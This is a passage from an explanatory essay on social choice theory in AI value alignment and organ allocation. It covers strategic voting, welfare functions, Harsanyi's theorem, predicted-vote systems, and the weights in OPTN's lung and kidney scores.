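Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but people can sometimes gain by submitting false ones. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that accept any rankings, always name a single winner and can elect at least three different options.

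Voters can manipulate instant runoff in the example with 100 people. B wins when everyone is honest, which is the worst result for the 40 people who rank the policies A, C, B. If eight of them put C first instead, the first choices become 35 for B, 33 for C and 32 for A. A is then eliminated, its votes go to C, and C beats B by 65 to 35. The eight prefer C to B, so they gain by misranking the policies. The theorem concerns a single voter, and nobody in this example can change the result alone. But if seven of the eight had honestly ranked C first, the eighth could have changed the winner by doing the same dishonestly.

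This misreport elected the Condorcet winner, so manipulation does not always make the outcome worse. Manipulation also requires knowing roughly how others will vote, which participants in a one-off survey rarely know. An organised campaign could know more, especially if the designer publishes the rule and repeats the survey.

Some rules do resist manipulation under narrower conditions. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the middle voter's favourite is strategyproof. If chance is allowed, random dictatorship is also strategyproof. It picks one voter at random and follows that person's first choice. In this example, it would choose A with probability 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%. Brandl and colleagues note that it is the only strategyproof lottery rule that never picks an option when there is another that everyone prefers.

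### Conflicts with rights and reasons

Sen showed in 1970 that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with individual rights. In his example, two people called Lewd and Prude consider who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then a scandalous novel. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

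Sen proved that a rule that accepts all preferences, respects unanimity and avoids cycles cannot give even two people the final say over one pair of options each. In his example, a book can be read by Prude, by Lewd or by nobody. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reading the book ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so respecting unanimity creates a cycle.

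Some philosophers reply that the rule should ignore meddlesome preferences about other people's private lives. Others object that Sen's condition misdescribes rights. A right to choose one's own reading can mean that the matter is never put to a vote, and a designer can likewise leave some questions out of the survey.

A different conflict, the discursive dilemma, arises when a group votes on reasons as well as conclusions. Suppose a three-member panel must move a patient up the liver transplant list if and only if her case is urgent and she is likely to survive the operation.

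| Panel member | Urgent? | Likely to survive? | Move her up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

When a group votes on linked questions, the majority can accept two reasons but reject the conclusion that follows from them, even if every member reasons correctly. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts in 1986. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold won't remove it. No rule can always give complete and consistent answers to linked questions if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, treats members equally, and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

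The usual remedies are to vote only on the reasons and deduce the conclusion, or to vote only on the conclusion. An algorithm that learned from the panel's final decisions would refuse the patient, while one that applied the agreed criteria to the majority's findings would move her up, even though both would be following the panel's majority.

### How averaging can shortchange a minority

Many moral AI projects learn how much weight each person gives to factors such as life-years or dependents, then average those weights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analysed how this averaging affects a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. The algorithm applies the population's average weights to every case.

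A set of weights can be drawn as an arrow. If the cases vary evenly in all directions, the angle between the two groups' arrows, divided by 180°, equals the share of cases on which they disagree. The minority's share of those disputes is then

angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the minority and the majority

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
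|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more. These figures assume that everyone reports honestly. If people misreport, the majority can always choose weights that bring the average exactly to its true position. When the two groups' true weights are 90° apart, a majority of 70% can do this by tilting its reported weights about 25° from its true ones, in the direction away from the minority's. Whenever the groups' reports reach a stable point, where neither group can gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. No stable point exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. People can misreport in these ways without coordinating, as long as they know the average and the size of each group.

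The model deliberately leaves out disagreements within groups and assumes that participants can report weights directly, whereas most surveys only let them choose between cases. If these two groups voted case by case, the majority would win every time, so averaging honestly reported weights is better for the minority than majority rule. It looks unfair only by the standard that a group with 30% of the people should win 30% of the disputes.

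Taking the median of each weight means no individual gains by lying, but in this model the majority always wins, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship gives the minority exactly its share and rewards honesty, but critics say it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explores spreading influence fairly over a long series of decisions. In a small test on Moral Machine data, a single model trained on everyone's combined answers performed much like a rule that picks the most popular option. This suggests pooling the data favours majorities even when nobody has chosen majority rule.

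### What the theorems mean for a designer

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible set of preferences, but many actual sets cause no trouble. In the liver example, C has a strong claim to be the public's choice, since it wins both the Borda count and every head-to-head vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that the political scientist William Riker and his followers took Arrow to have shown that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but that conclusion goes too far. A designer can run several rules on the same data and see whether they agree. Where they don't, the choice of rule decides the outcome. The theorems don't settle which condition to give up, because that depends on the purpose. For example, resistance to manipulation matters more where organised groups have a lot at stake, and a fair share for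 minorities matters more where the same groups repeatedly disagree.

Machine learning still involves a choice of voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard way of training language models on people's comparisons behaves like the Borda rule under ideal conditions, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links a newer method to maximal lotteries. The classical results still need some adapting because, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out, the options for an AI system are settings of a great many internal parameters rather than a short list of candidates. The paper offers a way to apply voting theory to these options and illustrates it with real preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

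Designers who publish their questions in advance should also publish the voting rule. Otherwise, someone who has already seen the 100 rankings could choose plurality to get A, instant runoff to get B, or the Borda rule to get C.

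## Weighing some people's gains against others' losses

Under majority rule, two people's slight gains outweigh a third person's disaster. A designer who wants to consider the size of gains and losses can use a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by how well off each person is. The table shows four people's utilities, which measure how well off they are, in an invented choice between three outcomes.

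| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 12 | 4 | 9,856 |
| H | 6 | 8 | 13 | 19 | 11.5 | 6 | 11,856 |
| P | 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10.5 | 8 | 11,088 |

A vote between M and P is a tie, with Cara and Dev for M and Ana and Ben for P. The vote doesn't show that moving from P to M lowers Ana and Ben's combined utility by 5 and raises Cara and Dev's by 11. M has the highest average utility. P wins under maximin, which chooses the option whose worst-off person does best. H has the highest product of utilities, which rises with each person's utility but falls sharply when anyone's is low.

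### Comparing one person's utility with another's

All of this assumes that a utility of 8 means the same for Ana as for Dev. If we measure Ana's utility in smaller units, so that her numbers become 40, 60 and 80, her life is no different, but the totals are now 84 for M, 100 for H and 114 for P, so P has the highest average. If we instead divide Dev's numbers by ten, he becomes the worst off in every outcome, and the maximin choice changes from P to M.

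To use the average, a designer has to know whether Dev gains more from M than Ana loses, but not which of them is better off. Maximin instead requires knowing who is worst off, but not how much anyone gains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either kind of comparison is enough to escape Arrow's impossibility result.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued influentially that comparisons of different people's utility have no scientific meaning, since nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make them constantly, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He suggests that a person's utility depends on her circumstances and on characteristics such as her genes, upbringing and experience. If the same psychological laws connect these to utility in everyone, a single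 function describes everyone's utility. We know little about that function, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but a mistaken comparison is still meaningful. He admits that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others enjoy abstract art that you don't enjoy yourself.

This is a good answer to the complaint that other minds are hidden, but a sceptic can accept that everyone follows the same psychological laws and still ask what determines the common scale for comparing their gains and losses. People's choices reveal only how each person ranks things for herself.

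Several other methods fix a scale directly:

- A designer can give everyone 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. But someone content with cheap food then counts as no better off than someone who gets the caviar she insists on, though satisfying her costs far more.
- Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit. People who notice finer differences would then count for more, which needs a justification of its own.
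- A designer can compare resources or other outward facts instead of feelings. The UK's liver score does this by counting a year of life as equal for everyone. Such measures are easier to defend in public, but they miss differences in what people can do with the same resources, or in how good a year is.

These are all conventions with moral consequences, and none of them proves that two people's utilities are equal, so a designer has to defend the one she picks.

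### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Even with comparable utilities, it isn't obvious why anyone should add them up. In 1955 Harsanyi offered a proof that starts from choices under risk. It uses expected utility theory, in which a person gives each outcome a utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and prefers the gamble with the highest sum. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles fit expected utility theory.
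- Society's ranking of gambles fits it too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and if in addition someone finds it better, society ranks it higher.

It follows that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every weight above zero

Suppose outcome X gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, Y gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and Z gives them 0.5 each. A coin toss between X and Y gives both people an expected utility of 0.5, so they are indifferent between the toss and Z, and society must be too. Society must also value the toss at the average of its values for X and Y. It must therefore value Z at that same average, adding nothing for Z's equality.

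The premises rule out caring about equality or fair chances for their own sake, even though they look modest. People who value equality can reject the third premise, because the toss, unlike Z, is sure to leave somebody with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. If society is indifferent between giving a kidney to Ana and giving it to Ben, expected utility theory makes it indifferent between either choice and tossing a coin to decide, although tossing a coin seems fairer.

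The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Measuring Ana's utility in units a tenth as large and dividing her weight by ten gives the same ranking, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has compared her units with Ben's, and Harsanyi's proof doesn't supply that comparison. Greaves accepts this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

### Whether the theorem is about well-being

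Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities only describe how people choose between gambles. Suppose Ana is indifferent between four more years of life for certain and a gamble with equal chances of sixteen more years and none. Her utility for four years is then half her utility for sixteen, as it would be if utility were the square root of the number of years. Perhaps the first four years would do her as much good as the next twelve, or perhaps every year would do her the same good and she dislikes risk. If she dislikes risk, adding up utilities means adding up square roots of well-being, which no classical utilitarian would accept because it favours the worse off.

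The economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991 and added that even the plain sum is a convention. An analyst could describe the same preferences with the squares of these utilities, and society's score would then be the sum of the square roots of those new numbers.

Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before expected utility theory, so Harsanyi could not have used the wrong one. She compares it to asking for a cube "twice as big", which could mean twice the width, surface area or volume. Harsanyi chose one precise meaning for the word, and on that meaning his theorem does support a weighted form of utilitarianism.

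Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a mathematical reply. They start with a classical utilitarian who adds up well-being when there is no risk, and assume that her ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that her measure of well-being must then match the utilities people reveal through gambles. But no such extension exists if every year does Ana the same good and she merely dislikes risk, so the assumption excludes the case that worried Sen. The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse tried a defence based on measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that they had spotted a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still found their defence inadequate.

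Greaves is probably right that much of this dispute is about words. But neither reply settles whether a patient's caution about gambles should affect how much her years of life count, which a designer still has to decide.

### From total welfare to maximin

Designers who want to favour the worse off can choose how strongly to do so. A standard family of welfare functions has one adjustable number, a, which is zero or more:

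W = sum of x^(1−a) / (1−a), or the sum of ln x when a = 1

Here x is a person's utility, which must be above zero. An extra unit for someone at level x adds about x^(−a) to the score. In outcome M, Ana has 4 and Ben has 8, so an extra unit for Ana counts 2^a times as much as one for Ben. The two units count equally at a = 0, while Ana's counts twice as much at a = 1, four times as much at a = 2 and about a thousand times as much at a = 10.

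When a = 0, the formula gives total welfare. When a = 1, it ranks outcomes by the product of utilities, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. As a becomes very large, the worst-off person's utility outweighs everything else and the formula approaches maximin. It ranks M first when a is below about 0.53, H first when a is between about 0.53 and 1.22, and P first when a is higher.

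A designer can therefore choose P without accepting maximin, which is far more extreme than this example suggests. Under maximin, giving four people 8 each is better than giving one person 7.9 and the other three 100 each. With a = 2, the formula ranks the second outcome much higher.

The drawback of the values between total welfare and maximin is that they require a meaningful zero. If everyone's utility goes up by 10 in every outcome, the averages and minimums keep their order, but the product is now 193,536 for M and 192,096 for H, so M overtakes H. Zero is clear enough for years of life, but not for happiness or survey ratings. The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that without a meaningful zero, a few plausible conditions rule out almost everything except total welfare and a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. One condition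 is that the person who will be best off whichever outcome is chosen mustn't always get their way.

### Applying welfare functions to an AI system

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, gives a way to choose an AI system's settings by their effects on people's welfare. It assumes linear utilities, which are weighted sums of features, like the scores in the Bradley–Terry model.

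Suppose a system decides which of two patients gets a kidney, and two kinds of case come up equally often. In the hard case, patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, but B has two more dependents. In the easy case, A would gain two more years and has two more dependents. Ana gives a weight of 0.1 to each year and 0.1 to each dependent, while Ben gives 0.1 to each year and 1 to each dependent. Both favour A in the easy case, but in the hard case Ana favours A and Ben favours B.

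A system's impact vector lists how much more of each feature its choices deliver, on average, than coin tosses would. If the system always picks A, its impact is 3 years and 0 dependents. If it picks B in the hard case and A in the easy one, its impact is −2 years and 1 dependent. A person's welfare is the sum of each feature's impact multiplied by the weight she gives that feature. The second policy gives Ana 0.1 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.1, so by her own standards it is worse than tossing coins. It gives Ben 0.1 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 0.8.

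On a graph with years on one axis and dependents on the other, the impacts that a system can achieve fill a parallelogram whose corners are the four policies that never randomise. With more features and cases, the shape becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. The paper's main theorem is that the feasible impacts always form a polytope, and that every point inside it corresponds to essentially one setting of the model. Welfare depends on the model's settings in a complicated way, but it is linear in the impacts, so standard optimisation methods can find the best point.

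Limits on harm cut off part of the polytope. For example, a designer might require that nobody does worse than under coin tosses. In the example, the system picks A in the easy case whatever the designer's aim, but its choice in the hard case varies:

| Rule | Chance of picking A in the hard case | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0% | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
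| Highest total with nobody below zero | 25% | 0 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Maximin | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a limit on harm works like extra weight for the people it protects. Here, the limit has the same effect as weighting Ana's welfare by 1.25. A designer can also allow losses in proportion to what everyone gains, or cap each person's loss at a share of the most that person could have gained.

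Maximising the total gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Ana doubles both of her reported weights, the system picks A in the hard case, and her true welfare rises from −0.1 to 0.3. Strategyproof rules prevent this by ignoring the size of the weights. The paper proves that a rule is strategyproof if it decides each case separately by votes for one side or the other, and never moves away from a side when that side gains a vote. Majority voting on each case and random dictatorship both qualify.

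Ignoring strength of preference can be expensive. When a few people care a great deal and most people weakly favour the other side, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The researchers measured the loss on four sets of real choices:

| Choices about | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority | Accuracy of linear utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
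| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. The last column shows how often the fitted weights predicted answers the researchers had held back. The weights did little better than guessing on trolley problems, so the 41.8% figure is not very reliable. The food data come from only 19 people.

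In the chatbot data, which cover 2,387 people, both the highest-total rule and random dictatorship left some people worse off than choosing between answers at random would have. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

Linear utilities may be too crude to capture the thresholds that Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney interviews. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding squared terms, which clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data. Even for that data, a system that ignored the squared terms lost just 1.1% of the achievable welfare.

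A more serious problem is that "welfare" here measures how well the system follows people's judgments, not how the patients fare, because the people in the kidney study were judging strangers. Larger fitted weights may also only mean that someone answered more consistently, so adding up everyone's welfare gives consistent people more influence. The paper cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using a weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't make one person's units of welfare comparable with another's.

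### Inferring a welfare function from past decisions

A designer can try to infer a from officials' past decisions instead of choosing its value. If an official who uses the formula above picks H over both M and P, her a must lie between about 0.53 and 1.22. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. It uses power means, a family of functions that rank outcomes as the formula does but can also give people different weights. The number of decisions an analyst needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if they are not.

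Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with the estimated utilities of 18 people involved with a food charity. They chose a value of a and a set of weights, simulated decisions with random errors rather than using the charity's real ones, and checked whether their algorithm could recover that value and those weights. The algorithm did better with more data and fewer errors, but its estimates of a were less stable when the true value was high. This may be because different values of a can lead to the same choice. In the table of outcomes, an official who picks P could have an a of 2 or 20.

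The method takes everyone's utilities as given, so it does not solve the problem of comparing them between people. It also assumes that officials were trying to maximise a welfare function of this kind. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, which helped medically vulnerable people but harmed students and parents. If officials closed schools partly because of legal limits or political pressure, an analyst using this method would mistake the effect of those constraints for a view about fairness.

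## Predicted votes and weighted scores in allocation systems

A designer who has settled on a rule still has to apply it to new cases every day, and nobody can poll the public each time a kidney becomes available. The designer can instead predict how people would vote on each case, or decide in advance how many points each consideration is worth and offer the organ to the patient with the most points.

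### How a predicted vote works

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, worked out a method for predicted votes, an approach that researchers also call virtual democracy. Their test case was the self-driving car that cannot avoid killing somebody. They meant the vote as a last resort, for dilemmas that neither better engineering nor the law can settle. In outline, it works like this:

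1. Each person compares pairs of options, ideally a few dozen.
2. A program fits a model of that person's preferences to her answers.
3. When a new case comes up, the program uses each model to predict how that person would rank the options.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings into one decision.

The team used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 players of the Moral Machine, an average of about 14 per player, well short of a few dozen.

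Each person's model is a set of weights, one for every feature of the options, and it predicts her choices with this formula:

P(person i prefers x to y) = Φ(wᵢ · (x − y))

Here x and y list the features of the two options, and wᵢ lists the person's weights. The dot product multiplies each difference in features by its weight and adds the results, which gives the gap between the options' utilities. Φ converts this gap into a probability using the bell curve, so a gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%. The Bradley–Terry model is very similar and differs mainly in the shape it assumes for the distribution of people's errors.

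### Averaging everyone's model into one

Consulting more than a million models for every decision would be slow, so Noothigattu and colleagues merge them into a single model by averaging people's weights. This usually saves a lot of computing, but it can change the result. Suppose three people's models are used to choose between two kidney patients. Patient A would gain ten more years of life, and patient B has two more dependents.

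| Model | Weight per year | Weight per dependent | Utility gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 84% |
| Finn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 84% |
| Gita | 0.1 | 2 | −3 | 0.1% |
| Average of the three | 0.17 | 1 | −0.33 | 37% |

Eva and Finn would vote for A and Gita for B, so A wins by two votes to one. But the averaged model picks B, because Gita's weight on dependents is large enough to outweigh the other two people's preference for A.

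With two options, the shortcut is safe when the mean and the median of people's utility gaps have the same sign, because the median shows which option most people prefer and the mean shows which one the averaged model picks. The signs normally match if opinions are spread evenly around a middle position, but they can differ if a minority has much larger weights than everyone else, either because its members care more or only because they answer more consistently. A designer may want an intense minority to prevail over a lukewarm majority, but should then disclose that the system adds up utilities rather than counting votes.

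Once preferences are merged, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first place under every rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and that never penalises an option for moving up in people's rankings. Plurality and the Borda rule both meet these conditions.

The proof pairs each ranking that puts the best option above some other option with the same ranking after those two are swapped. Under the merged model, the original ranking is at least as likely as the swapped one. The best option therefore has at least as much support as the other at every step, so a rule that responds to support can't choose the other option while rejecting the best.

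Real votes need not have that pattern, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. In the earlier example, 100 people rank three liver policies, and three voting rules produce three different winners. 25 people rank the policies C, B, A and 35 rank them B, C, A, which favors B over C. But 40 people rank them A, C, B and nobody ranks them A, B, C, which favors C over B. Neither policy has the consistent advantage that the proof requires, and no single merged model can reproduce these votes. Merging would remove the conflict between the voting rules from the data without resolving it.

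The merged model has a benefit for a machine that faces a different set of options each time. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if the Borda rule is applied to a merged model of the kind they use, removing losing options cannot change the winner. The Borda count on voters' own rankings lacks this guarantee. Suppose half of the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins with an average of 3 points to Y's 2.5. If the losing options U and V become unavailable, Y wins by 1.5 to 1.

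### A food charity's predicted vote

In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested predicted votes with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in the *WeBuildAI* project. Its volunteers collect surplus food from donors such as shops and drive it to organisations that feed people. Someone at the charity had to choose a recipient for each donation, and the nearest organisation was often not the neediest.

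The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's own staff. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, the number of people they served, local poverty, income and access to food, and how recently and how often they had received donations. They could also write their own scoring rule. They were then shown both their rule and the model fitted to their choices, and most picked the model as the one that represented them better.

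Linear utility models still mispredicted about a fifth of people's choices in Wojtowicz and colleagues' later work with the food data.

For each donation, the program predicts how every participant would rank the possible recipients, adds up the Borda points and recommends the top scorers to a member of staff. Participants also gave their views on how much influence each of the four groups should have, and the resulting weights gave staff the most and donors the least. Deciding how much each group's views count could easily matter more than the choice of voting rule.

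The researchers ran the system on the charity's past donations and compared its choices with those staff had made. The system sent more food to poorer areas with worse access to food, while adding little or no travel. Participants felt that their models reflected their beliefs and saw the process as fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group. People who spent hours building a system may judge it favourably, and a test on old records can't show how organisations would react to receiving less food than before. It is unclear whether the charity went on to use the system day to day.

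### Which voting rules survive prediction errors

If a program mispredicts a fifth of people's comparisons, the predicted vote may have a different winner from a real one. Kahng and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules are least affected by such errors. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a scrambled version of the person's true ranking, with small mistakes more likely than large ones. They proved that under the Borda rule, prediction errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if one truly leads the other by enough points. This result does not hold for rules that always follow head-to-head majorities.

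In the earlier example, 51 people rank three options A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A wins every head-to-head vote, while B wins the Borda count by 149 to 102. Swapping A and B when predicting a ranking is a small mistake for the first group, which ranks them next to each other, and a large one for the second, which ranks them at opposite ends. If the program makes this mistake for 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, A's predicted support against B falls from 51 to about 47, so A loses the head-to-head vote. B still wins the Borda count, and its lead widens to about 152 against 99.

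Surveying more people wouldn't fix the head-to-head result, because the mistakes would still hurt A just as much on balance. The Borda rule is less affected by them because it uses the distance between options in each ranking, and a typical mistake changes that distance only slightly.

The theorem is a good reason to use the Borda rule for predicted votes, but it doesn't show that the Borda winner is the right one. A rule that reliably picks B will do little to reassure somebody who thinks A should win because a majority prefers it. The proof also assumes that the program's mistakes about one person are independent of its mistakes about another. If all the models are linear, they will miss the thresholds that Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney interviews. Those mistakes can skew many people's predicted votes in the same direction, and no voting rule can correct them.

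### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange looks for swaps in which two such patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. Often several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants for different patients, so the exchange needs a way to choose between them.

Freedman and colleagues used the public's judgments to break ties in a kidney exchange. They first asked people which patient characteristics were acceptable grounds for priority. Then 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, which combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of general health. The researchers fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, which gave each type a weight. The program still arranges as many transplants as possible, and when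 several sets of swaps tie for the most, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight.

This method isn't a predicted vote, because it has no individual models and doesn't count anyone's ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues also object that the weights measure how often people choose a patient, not how much society gains from treating that patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the model gives the young patient nine times the weight, even though society may not gain nine times as much from treating her.

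The difference can matter even in a tie. Suppose one set of swaps would treat two patients with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another would treat two patients with weights of 0.45 each. The first set wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If the true social values were the square roots of these weights, the ranking of patients would stay the same, but the second set would win by about 1.34 to 1.26.

This problem may be small in practice. In the fuller version of the study, published in 2020, Freedman and colleagues simulated a kidney exchange and found that the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked patients in the same order. But using weights had a significant effect compared with giving nobody priority. Favoured types of patient got kidneys more often and disfavoured types less often, while the number of transplants stayed the same.

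Using online workers' rankings only to break ties protects patients less than it seems to. A patient ranked low because she used to drink could lose her chance of a kidney, and she and her doctor might never know there had been a tie.

### From comparing criteria to awarding points

The US transplant network, OPTN, asks people to compare considerations instead of patients. Under its continuous distribution policy, every candidate gets a composite score, and weights determine how much each consideration contributes. To help set the weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare criteria two at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other. OPTN ran the exercise with its expert committees and invited other members of the transplant community, including patients. These volunteers are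 not a random sample of patients, let alone of the public.

Suppose a participant thinks urgency counts twice as much as survival after the transplant, and survival counts twice as much as waiting time. If she is consistent, she also thinks urgency counts four times as much as waiting time.

| | Compared with urgency | Compared with survival | Compared with waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 |
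| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting time | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Dividing each number by its column total gives the same weights in all three columns: 4/7 for urgency, 2/7 for survival and 1/7 for waiting time.

People are rarely so consistent. If she says urgency counts only three times as much as waiting time, the columns no longer agree and the analyst has to find a compromise. One common method multiplies the numbers in each row, takes the cube root and rescales the results to add up to one. Her weights become about 54%, 30% and 16%. Analysts can combine several people's answers in a similar way, but this can hide a sharp disagreement. If one person thinks urgency counts four times as much as waiting time and another thinks the reverse, the combined answer is that the two count equally, which neither of them believes.

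The weights also can't be interpreted until someone decides how to score each consideration. For example, a designer might score urgency and survival from 0 to 1, and waiting time as a share of some maximum.

| Patient | Urgency | Survival | Years waited | Score if ten years is the maximum | Score if five years is the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

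E ranks first when the maximum is ten years and F ranks first when it is five, although the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in both cases. A participant who says that urgency is "twice as important" as survival has probably not thought about the range of either. The committee that sets these rating scales can therefore have as much influence as the people who compare the criteria.

### The lung score

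Lungs were the first organ to move to continuous distribution, in March 2023. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, lists the original weights and the revised weights now in effect.

| Consideration | Weight from 2023 | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over a year on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival over five years after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match hard to find | 15% | 14.2% |
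| Being under 18 (20% originally) or having once donated an organ (5%) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient, mainly distance | 10% | 15% |

Before the score took effect, Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of it, using data on people who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. In the simulations, deaths on the list were 36% to 47% lower than under the previous system. The reduction was largest when the score gave less weight to distance and more to survival on the list. A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found that access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with antibodies against many donors. Patients with blood type O were still at a disadvantage, and lungs were travelling further.

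Another problem, a rise in allocation out of sequence, led to the revision. In this practice, organs go to somebody other than the next patient on the list. HRSA's preliminary analysis linked the rise for lungs to the new score. In November 2025, OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 (OPTN, 2025) to raise the weight on ease of placement to 15% as an emergency measure and cut all the other weights in proportion.

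Raising the weight on distance by five percentage points can reorder patients. Suppose one patient leads another by 12 points on everything except distance, where she gets no points and the other patient gets the maximum. Under the 2023 weights, that maximum is 10 points, so she ranks ahead by 2. Under the new weights, her lead on the other factors shrinks to 11.3 points, the other patient gets 15 for being close, and she ranks behind by 3.7.

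OPTN's lung committee had serious doubts about the change because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling and the committee's hurried modelling linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, reports that the committee voted unanimously against the change. OPTN reports that all the members were uncomfortable with it, but that nine voted for a weight of 15% and a particular distance scale as the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting, and three abstained. Both accounts may be true, because the committee held an extra meeting on the day of the board's vote.

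HRSA (2026) invited public comments until July 3, but only after the new weights had taken effect, which they had by May 2026. Several commenters objected that a score meant to reflect medical need now gave more weight to logistics. A study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, reported by RT Magazine, supports part of this complaint. It found that policies that emphasize distance more rank patients lower if they are hard to match, such as those with blood type O. The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts a permanent version.

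### The kidney score

OPTN has been developing a similar score for kidneys for years, and its method has changed. Comparing criteria shows what people think is important, but not how a set of weights will affect patients. With researchers at MIT, the kidney committee began to work backwards from results. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023) describes tuning the policy with a focus on transplant rates for children, access for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors, and travel distances.

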